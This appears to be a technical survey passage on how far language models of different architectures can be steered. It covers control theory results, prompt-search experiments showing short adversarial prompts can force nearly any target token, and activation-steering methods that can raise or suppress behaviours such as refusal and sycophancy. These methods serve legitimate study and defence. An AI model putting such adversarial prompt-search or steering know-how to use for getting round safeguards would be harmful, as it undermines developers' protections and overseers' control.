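Some limits apply to every sufficiently powerful system and so cannot show which architecture is harder to steer. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 result that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its weights are rational numbers, its units calculate with unlimited precision, and it can run for any number of steps. One can therefore build a network with a unit that reaches 1 if and only if a given program eventually stops. Since no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, none can determine for every network whether that unit will reach 1.

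*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) uses this construction to show that no algorithm can always tell whether the probabilities a recurrent model gives to all finite texts add up to 1. Similarly, Alsmann and Lange (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that no algorithm can determine for every state-space model whether some input leads it to an accepting state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves a similar result for an ordinary network without internal loops whose output becomes its next input. Such a network needs only three numbers to simulate a machine with two counters.

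This doesn't contradict Sontag and Sussmann's result, whose condition anyone can check by looking at B. Their controller sends an arbitrary signal into every unit and can override what the network would otherwise compute. The proofs for recurrent and looped networks are about networks that run without such a controller.

Deployed models have a limited context and calculate with a fixed number of digits. Either restriction makes the question about state-space models decidable, but Alsmann and Lange found that it remains hard. When the input length is limited, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of that many marks. A computer can then check a proposed input quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. With fixed-precision arithmetic, the problem is PSPACE-complete or in the larger class EXPSPACE, depending on how the number of digits is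 specified. For real models, finding such an input is therefore possible in principle but may take too much computation.

### Learned weights, real inputs and behaviour

Most of the positive results hold for almost all weights, but a real model's weights may be among the exceptions. Mamba-2 is an example, because its design makes the rates equal. A model's weights may also be close to an exception, as in the layer with rates of 0.9 and 0.89.

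The controllability theorem for tanh networks also assumes that signals can be as strong as necessary. A single unit with x′ = tanh(2x + u) meets the theorem's condition. But if u has to stay between −1 and 1, once x is above 0.5, it can only rise.

Tokens restrict the input further. Suppose the state has one coordinate and the vocabulary has two tokens, one that halves the state and one that halves it and adds ½. Starting from 0, texts can bring the state as close as desired to any number between 0 and 1. For example, the sequence add, halve, add gives 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. If the tokens instead divide the state by three, and the second adds ⅔, the state after any text is either at most ⅓ or at least ⅔, so no prompt can bring it near ½. Both versions pass Kalman's test if the input can be any number, so the gap comes from combining faster fading with a limited set of tokens.

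All these theorems are about a network's states, not its behaviour. An overseer who only wants to know the current value of node 1 in the 1,001-node network needs to read only that node. But someone who can put a network into any state still has to find out which states make it refuse a dangerous request.

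## Steering by prompt: which outputs can be reached

Most people can steer a language model only by typing, so they can get the output they want only if some prompt produces it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats whether such a prompt exists as a control problem, with the prompt as the control input, and tests this on real models.

### Tokens as state and input

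Bhargava and colleagues define the state as the whole text so far, which grows by one token at each step. At each step, the controller either adds a token or lets the model write one. The output is the last few tokens of the text. They removed the randomness by always taking the model's most likely token (greedy decoding).

A desired continuation y is *reachable* from a fixed text x₀ if placing some prompt u before x₀ makes the model itself generate y after x₀. Rₖ(x₀) is the set of outputs reachable from x₀ with prompts of at most k tokens. A model is fully output controllable if every text is reachable from every x₀.

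Nobody can check every text, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is *k-ε controllable* on that dataset if

Pr[y ∉ Rₖ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can elicit 970 of 1,000 targets, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on those targets. The same model would have a larger ε on stranger targets.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier theory that covers only meaningful sentences, defined as those someone could assemble from pieces of text found on the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce that sentence almost certainly within a finite number of steps.

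Soatto and colleagues analysed a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding one token. To control the last two tokens, the user has to make the model write the first and can then add the second. They proved that this is possible if, whatever the earlier text, each choice of the user's latest token makes the model write a different token, and every token can be produced this way. Ordinary words don't meet this condition, since "the" is often the most likely word after both "in" and "of". The condition they proved necessary is much weaker, requiring only that each token has some context that makes the model write it.

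To apply these theorems to actual chatbots, Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one, with none left out. They conclude that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot to any meaning, and that its designer could add safeguards against this. Both the postulate and the restriction to sensible text are open to doubt. An attacker has no reason to type only sensible sentences, and Soatto and colleagues accept that nobody can predict the reachable set once the input is gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues object that this makes the results hard to use in practice.

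### A limit on one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that a single attention layer cannot reach some targets. Attention averages value vectors, some of which come from the prompt and the rest from the fixed text x₀. Let Yᵢ be the output at position i without a prompt. Yᵢ has one component along the target and another, of length sᵢ, at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the second component.

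The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector, so it limits how much each prompt vector can contribute. Let σ_q, σ_key and σ_v be the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. Let M_x and M_u be the lengths of the longest vectors in the text and the prompt, and n the number of entries in a key. The score that position i gives to a prompt vector is then at most

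α = σ_q σ_key M_x M_u / √n.

Attention turns a score into a weight by exponentiation, so the weight is at most e^α. The value vector that it multiplies has length at most σ_v M_u. Together, k prompt vectors contribute at most k e^α σ_v M_u. The part they must cancel is gᵢsᵢ, where gᵢ is the total weight that position i gives to the fixed text. Attention finally divides everything by the sum of all weights, but this shrinks both sides equally. The target is therefore unreachable if, at any position,

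sᵢ > k e^α σ_v M_u / gᵢ.

The right-hand side grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so longer prompts leave fewer targets excluded.

Suppose the fixed text alone gives the output (0, 1) with a total weight of 1, and each prompt vector can add a value of length up to 0.2 with a weight of up to 1.65. For any target on the horizontal axis, sᵢ is 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.33k, so three prompt vectors cannot reach it. Four can reach (0.1, 0) if the controller can choose weights and values freely within these limits. No number of prompt vectors can reach (1, 0), because attention averages the values, and no average of these values has a first coordinate above 0.2. The inequality does not exclude (1, 0) for four or more prompt vectors, so a target can satisfy it and still be unreachable.

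The theorem does not extend to a whole model because the proof holds the vectors of the fixed text constant. After one layer, those vectors depend on the prompt, so no part of the second layer's input stays constant. A real transformer also has skip connections and blocks that process each token separately, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to these as an open problem. The theorem's target is also a set of vectors, but many different vectors can lead a model to write the same word.

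### What ten tokens could do in 2023

Bhargava and colleagues experimented on three older open models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a single token as the target, and searched for a prompt that would make it the model's most likely next token. They used one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another, greedy coordinate gradient, for prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient uses the model's gradients to propose replacements for prompt tokens and keeps those that work best.

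| Target token | Share reached with up to 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The actual next token, for 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens | at least 97% in all three models |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model ranks highest, for 25 passages | at least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

A prompt of four tokens or fewer made some of the model's lowest-ranked tokens its top choice. Among the targets in the last row that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of prompt needed. A developer therefore can't rule out an output just because the model ordinarily gives it a tiny probability.

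The percentages are lower limits because the search examined only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts.

Some tokens can be impossible to elicit under greedy decoding. The output layer has a vector for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's final activations. If a token's vector lies inside a triangle formed by three others, its score is a weighted average of theirs and can never exceed all three, so no prompt can make the model rank that token first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) checked many public models for such tokens and found them in only 13 translation models, where they were all noisy and infrequent. This limit therefore probably explains few of Falcon's failures. It also comes from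 an output layer of a kind that recurrent and state-space models may use as well as transformers.

Bhargava and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of different model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They put Llama's vocabulary at 30,000 tokens, less than half of Falcon's. With prompts limited to ten tokens, Falcon has about 2,500 times as many possible prompts as Llama, and targets drawn from the vocabulary come from a different set of tokens for each model. Even two models with identical layers could get different scores just because their tokenizers differ.

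### Counting prompts and outputs

For longer outputs, counting gives a stricter limit. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, so a model cannot have more reachable outputs than there are prompts. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for controllers that can intervene at every token. After t generated tokens, the number of reachable outputs is at most the smaller of Vᵗ and Uᵗ, where V is the vocabulary size and U is the number of inputs available at each step.

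With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V¹⁰ ten-token prompts and V²⁰ twenty-token texts, so from a given starting point the prompts can reach at most one in every V¹⁰ of those texts. This limit holds for every architecture that takes tokens as input. It matters less when the prompt can be as long as the output, because a user can write out the desired text and ask a capable model to repeat it.

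Architectures do differ when texts are very long. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the fixed-size state of a state-space model as a bottleneck. The prompt affects what the model writes only through that state, so under greedy decoding the model cannot produce more different outputs than it has possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a state of one million 16-bit numbers can distinguish all texts of about a million tokens, but not all longer ones. A transformer's cache grows with the text, so it has no such limit until the context is full. This difference follows from the design, however the models are trained, but hardly anyone needs exact control over a million tokens.

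Short prompts are limited largely because each token must come from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, so a single typed token can select only one of V outputs. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) replaced the typed prompt with one trained input vector, whose entries can take any value. That vector could make a model reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly.

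In the same experiment, the state-space model Mamba-1.4B reproduced 512-token texts from a single vector, as did the transformers Llama-3.2-1B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, and the paper calls its results architecture-agnostic. But larger Mamba models used more of their vector's theoretical capacity, while larger models in the transformer family Pythia used less, so comparing architectures at only one size can mislead.

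Reproducing a text exactly may also have little to do with ordinary prompting. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up that lengthened the text token by token, found that the frozen model limits how much a vector can hold. Attention concentrated on the vector in much the same way for 32 tokens as for 512. According to the paper, this is consistent with the vector triggering relatively fixed circuits in the model rather than storing information more densely as the text grows.

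### Sampling ordinary requests

Most users ask for what they want and correct the model if it gets it wrong, rather than searching through millions of odd prompts. Cheng and colleagues built the GenCtrl toolkit for this kind of back-and-forth. It draws prompts from a distribution that the researcher chooses, runs the model and measures the replies. Because it treats the model as a black box, it works with any architecture.

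GenCtrl makes the problem finite by dividing the measured quantity into bins. For formality on a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 gives ten bins. It then ignores any bin that the sampled prompts hit with a probability below a threshold p. A single sample misses a given remaining bin with a probability of at most 1 − p, and m samples all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, the researcher needs

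m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and never fewer than N. For 10 bins with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, this is log(0.005)/log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Google's Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, 104 samples met the guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

Another bound covers controllability, which requires reaching the same values from different starting points. GenCtrl estimates the reachable set for each of k starting texts and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. If fewer than a share 1 − α of all starting texts can reach a bin, it survives this test with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. The required number of starting texts is

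k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε is the error that the researcher tolerates and δ_C is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and both other values at 0.05, k is 57.

Errors in the separate reachable sets also add up. If each of 57 sets is correct with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the final result is only about 5%. To restore 95% confidence, a researcher could use 64 starting texts with 198 samples each, or about 12,700 dialogues. GenCtrl searches for the combination that needs the fewest dialogues.

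In these results, "unreachable" means rare among the sampled prompts. If one prompt in a hundred produces a certain value, 104 samples will miss it about 35% of the time, and they will almost certainly miss a value that one prompt in a million produces. Bhargava and colleagues search for such rare prompts, so their method is more useful for estimating what an attacker might achieve, while GenCtrl is more useful for estimating whether ordinary users get what they request. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees do not apply to a different distribution of prompts.

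### Formality, word length and pictures

Cheng and colleagues asked three models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for text at a random level of formality. An automatic scorer rated each reply. If the score didn't match the request, the next message gave the model the requested and actual scores, for up to five turns. Without examples in the request, no model covered the whole range of formality, and all three tended to write formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

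Feedback worked unevenly even in Qwen3-4B, the best performer on this task. Asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it kept slightly rewording an instruction to proceed to a designated location. Every version scored above 99%, despite feedback each time that the text was too formal.

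The ranking of the models changed from task to task. The table shows how much of the desired range each model covered after five turns when the request included examples. A value counts as covered if the model can reach it from at least 90% of starting texts.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | part | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
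| Odd or even number | part | 100% | part |
| Length of a string | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |

Qwen3-4B covered the whole range on one task and almost none of it on another. When asked for a high average word length, it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. All three models are transformers of similar size, so the type of architecture can't explain these differences. The remaining possible explanations are training, data and the finer details of each design.

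In Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range also rose steadily with size when the request contained no examples. The match between requested and actual formality improved most among the smallest models and levelled off at around 4 billion parameters. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

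Image generators did worse on tasks that sound just as simple. Cheng and colleagues requested between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. When they asked for an object in a particular corner, the models tended to put it in the centre. When they requested a level of colour saturation, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced the whole range, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was below 0.1. Every level was reachable in the formal sense, but a user who asked for one had little chance of getting it.

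### State-space and diffusion language models

None of the available comparisons isolates the effect of architecture on prompt control from the effects of size, data and training. Some indirect evidence comes from *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways of adapting Mamba, a state-space model, to new tasks. Prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, averaged 63.8 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 81.2 for LoRA, which makes small changes to the weights. On summarisation, the two methods scored within a point of each other on the most common measure.

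Galim and colleagues conclude that methods that work through the input are generally ineffective on these models. Their results are more mixed for Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. Prompt tuning scored 74.9 at turning questions into database queries, the best of any method they tried on Jamba, but 6.3 at turning structured data into sentences, compared with 37.8 for LoRA. They did not test a matching transformer, so prompt tuning's weakness could come from the tasks or the training procedure rather than the architecture.

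*State-offset Tuning* (2025) suggests why the architecture might matter. In transformers, trained vectors work about equally well before or after the text, but in state-space models their effect fades as the model reads more tokens. The fading in Mamba-2's update rule makes this plausible. If every fading factor in the lowest layer were 0.9, the contributions of ever earlier tokens would form a geometric series that adds up to at most ten times the contribution of one token, so lengthening the prompt would help little. In attention, by contrast, the limit that Bhargava and colleagues proved keeps rising with the length of the prompt.

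However, trained models can set their fading factors close to 1, and measurements are less clear. Mabrok and Zafari describe a bias towards recent tokens in Mamba, but when they compared positions directly, prompt tokens had more influence than generated tokens. Their score adds up a token's effects on all later outputs, which favours early tokens. It also depends heavily on training data. For reasoning prompts, it averaged 214 in one 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 292 in another of the same size and design trained on more carefully filtered data. If data alone can raise the score by more than a third, a similar gap between a Mamba model and a transformer would be weak evidence of a difference due to architecture.

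In addition to prompting a diffusion language model, an operator can fix certain words anywhere in the draft, such as the brackets and field names of a form, and the model fills in the rest using the text on both sides. A left-to-right model can also complete a form, but it writes each entry without seeing the later parts, unless the prompt describes them. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) therefore proposes structured output as a task that suits diffusion models, and tests whether the result has the right structure, keeps the content accurate and avoids invented facts. But fixing words in the draft amounts to writing part of the output, which Bhargava and colleagues exclude, so success at this task would not show that prompts alone steer diffusion models better.

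*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It compares the general strengths of a left-to-right transformer and a diffusion transformer trained on the same data, with the same computing budget and hardware. Researchers could test steerability on such a pair if both models used the same tokenizer. They could search for rare prompts as Bhargava and colleagues did, sample ordinary requests with GenCtrl, and repeat both tests at several model sizes and on several tasks. To compare attention with a state-space layer, they would need to train another pair that differs only in that layer.

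## Steering by changing internal activations

Someone running a model can steer it without a prompt by editing its activations, often with a single vector. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), Subramani and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a vector fed into an LSTM could make it write a chosen sentence exactly. LSTMs are a type of recurrent network that dominated language modelling at the time, before transformers replaced them.

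### From examples to a steering vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of examples. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) used it to compare architectures in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*. Their examples were multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One question, from an earlier version of the paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), asks whether the model consents to being changed to speak less formally.

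Each question is used twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The researcher runs the model on both versions and records the activations at the answer letter. The steering vector for a layer is

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

The same questions appear on both sides, so most of their content cancels, and v points from one kind of answer to the other. While the model writes, the operator adds αv to the activations at that layer for every token. α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues usually kept α between −3 and 3.

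Suppose each activation has only two entries, with a mean of (3, 1) for answers that show the behaviour and (1, 2) for the others. Then v, the first mean minus the second, is (2, −1). Adding 0.5v to the activation (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), halfway between the two means.

If α is too large, the generated text loses coherence. In most current transformers, each block receives a copy of the activations rescaled to a standard size. If the original activation has length 10 and the added steering vector has length 100, the rescaled copy consists almost entirely of the steering vector. The information about the preceding text shrinks to roughly a tenth of its usual size, so the model's output can stop following from that text.

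### Feedback control across layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers of a model as time steps. At layer k, the error r(k) is the mean activation on prompts that show the desired behaviour minus the mean on the prompts to be steered. Ordinary steering adds a fixed multiple of this error, which engineers call proportional control. For small changes, the error follows

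r(k+1) = A(k)r(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k),

where u(k) is the added vector, A(k) describes how the layer transforms small changes, and w(k) collects the differences between prompts that this linear approximation misses.

Proportional control generally leaves some error. Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 1, A is 1, and w adds 0.1 at every layer. A controller that removes half the error at each layer reduces it to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, but the error eventually settles at 0.2. There, the correction of 0.1 only cancels the 0.1 that the next layer adds.

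*PID steering* adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until it cancels the constant disturbance. In the example, with K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and no derivative term, the error falls below zero at the fourth layer, overshoots to about −0.16 and then settles at 0. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that this term does not increase the first overshoot. They also prove that the integral term can cancel only disturbances in directions that A(k) can produce, so the controllability limit remains.

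On the small transformer Gemma2-2B, PID steering reduced the share of toxic replies from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the best earlier method. The difference between the two methods is within the reported spread of ±0.21 points. On Llama3-8B, PID steering reduced toxicity from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the best earlier method. It also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 53.1 to 51.3, and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 13.98 to 15.22.

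The feedback here is limited. The controller works with averages over example prompts, and the resulting vectors then stay fixed, so it does not react to the reply the model is writing. Nguyen and colleagues call the behaviour of the error architecture-agnostic, and their equation could describe any stack of layers. But the experiment they cite for this claim compares two sizes of Gemma, and all the language models they tested were transformers.

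### Recurrent models against transformers

Paulo and colleagues expected the compressed, fixed-size state of recurrent models to make them easier to steer than transformers. The operator can also intervene on the state itself.

The researchers compared two pairs of models. The first pair was Mamba 2.8b, a state-space model, and BTLM-3b, a transformer. Both had the same pretraining dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same chat data. The second, larger pair was RWKV-v5 7b, a recurrent model, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a transformer. This pair is less well matched because RWKV received the researchers' chat training, while Llama already had its own.

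The reported results are for the layer with the strongest effect for each behaviour and multiplier, and the middle layers generally worked best. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM for many of the behaviours. RWKV also responded less than Llama for some behaviours, but more consistently. Llama's larger effects did not always grow with the multiplier.

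These results do not support the expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer through their activations, but they are only weak evidence that such models are harder to steer. Activation sizes differ greatly between models, so Paulo and colleagues did not rescale the steering vectors to a common length. The same multiplier can therefore mean a different amount of control effort in each model.

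The effect of steering also varied more between behaviours than between the two smaller models. In both models, sycophancy hardly changed, while the most responsive behaviour changed by 0.15 or 0.2. Someone who tested only sycophancy would have concluded that neither architecture can be steered this way.

Paulo and colleagues then applied the same method to the recurrent state, subtracting the mean state without the behaviour from the mean state with it. Adding the resulting vector to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Editing the state and the activations together usually worked slightly better than editing either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, probably because editing the activations already changes the state.

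A single edit to the state can also work. The researchers built a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state just before the reply, and the model replied in French with a story about a dog. The edit may not have lasted through the whole story, since the French words already written would also make the model more likely to continue in French.

The same method may work on both architectures partly because they learn similar internal features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each Pythia feature, the paper looked for the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar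 set of tokens.

The average correlation between the matched features was 0.681, compared with 0.725 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points. Changing the architecture therefore made only slightly more difference than changing the starting point. One systematic difference was that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later, so a vector added at a single position might need to be added at a different position in each architecture.

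### Bottlenecks in state-space models

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations instead of adding a vector to them. From measurements of Mamba-130M, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through a narrow set of parameters. Disabling parts of that layer disrupted the model's predictions far more than the same intervention in the neighboring layers.

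Within layer 20, they found that 668 of 768 components vary strongly with Δ, the quantity that determines how much a new token changes Mamba's state. They then set each of the 668 to zero in turn and measured how much next-token accuracy fell. They multiplied the 435 components that mattered most by 5 and another 155 by 2, using the same settings for every task. This changes about three quarters of the 768 components, a much broader edit than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

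The paper gives several average gains, which belong to different sets of models:

| Models and tests | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Seven state-space models, six benchmarks | 8.27% |
| The same, without cases that did not improve | 23.0% |
| Mamba-130M alone, six benchmarks | 23.32% |

The conference abstract of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* gives 8.27% for five models instead of seven. Leaving out cases that did not improve raises the average, so the first row best summarizes how well the method transfers.

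Other figures are hard to reconcile. Mohan and colleagues report that Mamba's largest gain was 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval, yet the average that should include this gain is higher, at 23.32%. The two numbers may be in different units. But in a separate comparison of layers, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering.

The benchmarks test skills such as answering questions, retrieving facts from long texts and following instructions. A higher score doesn't show that an operator can make the model more honest or less willing to help with a crime.

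Mohan and colleagues compared architectures more directly by disabling components related to factual knowledge in Mamba and GPT-2 Small, then measuring perplexity on nine types of fact, such as capitals and record labels. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine, by between 46% and 475%. In GPT-2 Small, it fell for seven and rose for two. If Mamba's knowledge does depend on fewer components, editing them could have a large effect but also do more damage. However, the models were trained on different data, and the interventions may not have been comparable because Mamba's Δ has no direct equivalent in a transformer.

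### When a steering vector changes the expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, adding a steering vector can unintentionally change which experts process a token. The router multiplies the activation h by a matrix R to score each expert, then selects the experts with the highest scores. Adding a vector u changes the scores by Ru, so the token may go to different experts from the ones that were active when the researcher computed u.

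Suppose a token's activation is (0.2, 1) and the router picks expert A if the first entry is positive and expert B if it is negative. Adding (−0.5, 2) changes the first entry to −0.3, so the token goes to B. Adding (0, 2) instead makes the same change to the second entry, but the token still goes to A.

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer. Four existing steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average. Keeping the experts that the unsteered model would have used raised the average to 51.8%.

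Their method removes from u everything that would change the router's scores. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the router responds to, the edited vector is

u − QQᵀu.

With eight experts, this removes at most eight directions out of thousands. The edit can still change the scores in later layers, so the method also compares the steered run with an unsteered one and removes those changes at selected layers. Across six mixture-of-experts models, it raised average accuracy on a truthfulness test from 41.0% to 58.6%. On a test of replacing one fact with another, success rose from 16.8% to 96.3%.

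Zhang and colleagues also found that routing depends more on a request's topic than on how the model responds. Switching from a coding task to a translation task changed which experts the model used much more than getting it to refuse did. Steering vectors for behaviour can therefore work without changing which experts are used.

An operator can also steer a model by choosing its experts. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, 2026) biased the selection of experts in seven models. In one test, meant to stop models from giving personal opinions on political questions, the share of these questions on which they took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%. Zhang and colleagues warn that overriding the router can harm a model's other abilities, although te Lintelo reports that the models still answered other questions.

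Mixture-of-experts models were hard to steer with methods designed for other transformers, but a fairly simple correction restored much of the lost steering effect. Operators can also steer these models through the router, which models without experts don't have.

### Repeated edits in diffusion models

An operator can intervene each time a diffusion language model passes over its draft. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared Dream-7B, a diffusion model, with Qwen-2.5-7B, which writes from left to right. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, added the direction of a chosen feature to the model's activations, and measured how strongly the corresponding concept appeared in the text. To account for fluency, their overall score also adds 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity. The table shows Dream's results with an autoencoder trained on the blank positions of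 drafts.

| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering is often more effective in diffusion models, with scores typically two to ten times as high in deep layers. But most of that advantage comes from layer 27, where steering barely affected Qwen. When each model is steered at its best layer, the concept gains are 0.28 and 0.35. In the first three rows, Dream's concept gain is no higher than Qwen's, and its overall score is higher only because its text lost less fluency.

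The difference at layer 27 may be due to what happens after the edit. In Qwen, few layers remain to process the edit before the model picks a token. In Dream, the result goes back into the draft, and every layer processes it again in the next pass. Dream also received the edit at all positions in each of 30 passes, so the comparison matches the strength of each edit but not the total amount of editing.

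Editing activations at every pass is often wasteful. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked when four diffusion models settle the topic, sentiment and style of a text. In MDLM, a small model, half of the change in topic features occurred in the first 2% of the generation process, and half of the change in sentiment features occurred in the first 23%. In Dream, all three attributes emerged only in the last quarter.

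To find the best schedule, they set up a problem much like the minimum-energy calculation in control theory. An edit of strength αₜ at step t shifts the attribute by sₜαₜ and reduces text quality by ½cₜαₜ². The schedule that achieves a given total shift with the least loss of quality makes αₜ proportional to sₜ/cₜ. If only one step in ten has any effect and cₜ is the same at every step, concentrating the edits on the effective step shifts the attribute √10, or about 3.2, times as far as spreading them evenly, for the same loss of quality.

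Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so Zhou and colleagues estimated the schedule from when the relevant features become active. Across seven steering tasks, steering on this schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering did.

Their measurements also show that the features depend on the behaviour and the training. In all four models, each topic feature distinguished its two classes of text two to three times as strongly as a sentiment feature did. MDLM and another model, SEDD, have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, and their features were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.08. MDLM and Dream differ in architecture and by a factor of 56 in size, yet their features had an average similarity of 0.23. The training objective therefore affected the features more than the architecture did.

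### Edits that fade inside a loop

In models that run the same layers several times, an edit to the activations may not persist from one loop to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two such models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn runs a core of four layers as many times as the user chooses, which was 16 in this study. Wang and Reid measured how sensitive later activations are to earlier ones, averaged over 1,000 texts, and used the results to find directions that correspond to particular words.

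Wang and Reid traced the concept of Italy through Ouro as it processed a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Both the second and third loops represented Italy, but a linear map from one loop to the next did not carry the concept across. Ouro is trained so that the activations at the end of each loop predict the next token. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its result into a form close to words, and the next loop rebuilds the concept from it. If an operator edits only one loop, the next therefore restores the original content, so the operator has to maintain the edit through all the remaining loops.

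In Huginn, edits worked only within about two repetitions of the core, and editing the last few repetitions was as effective as editing all of them. The model keeps its content by recomputing it from the input, which it receives again at each repetition. Huginn could name a concept it had computed itself in 98% of trials, but it never named a concept that researchers had inserted in 97 trials, whereas Ouro could name inserted concepts.

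Wang and Reid link Ouro's ability to name inserted concepts to its training on the output of every loop. This explanation remains uncertain because they studied only two looped models, which also differ in how many layers they repeat. But their results show that a looped model that is hard to steer with a single edit can still respond well to edits made at the right time.

The activations that enter a loop can also determine which computation it performs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trained a small looped transformer to follow arrows from node to node in a graph, then froze its weights and trained a linear map to change the activations before one additional loop. That loop moved one step along the path in 48.2% of cases without the map and 99.6% with it. A different map made the same loop move two steps in 98.2% of cases.

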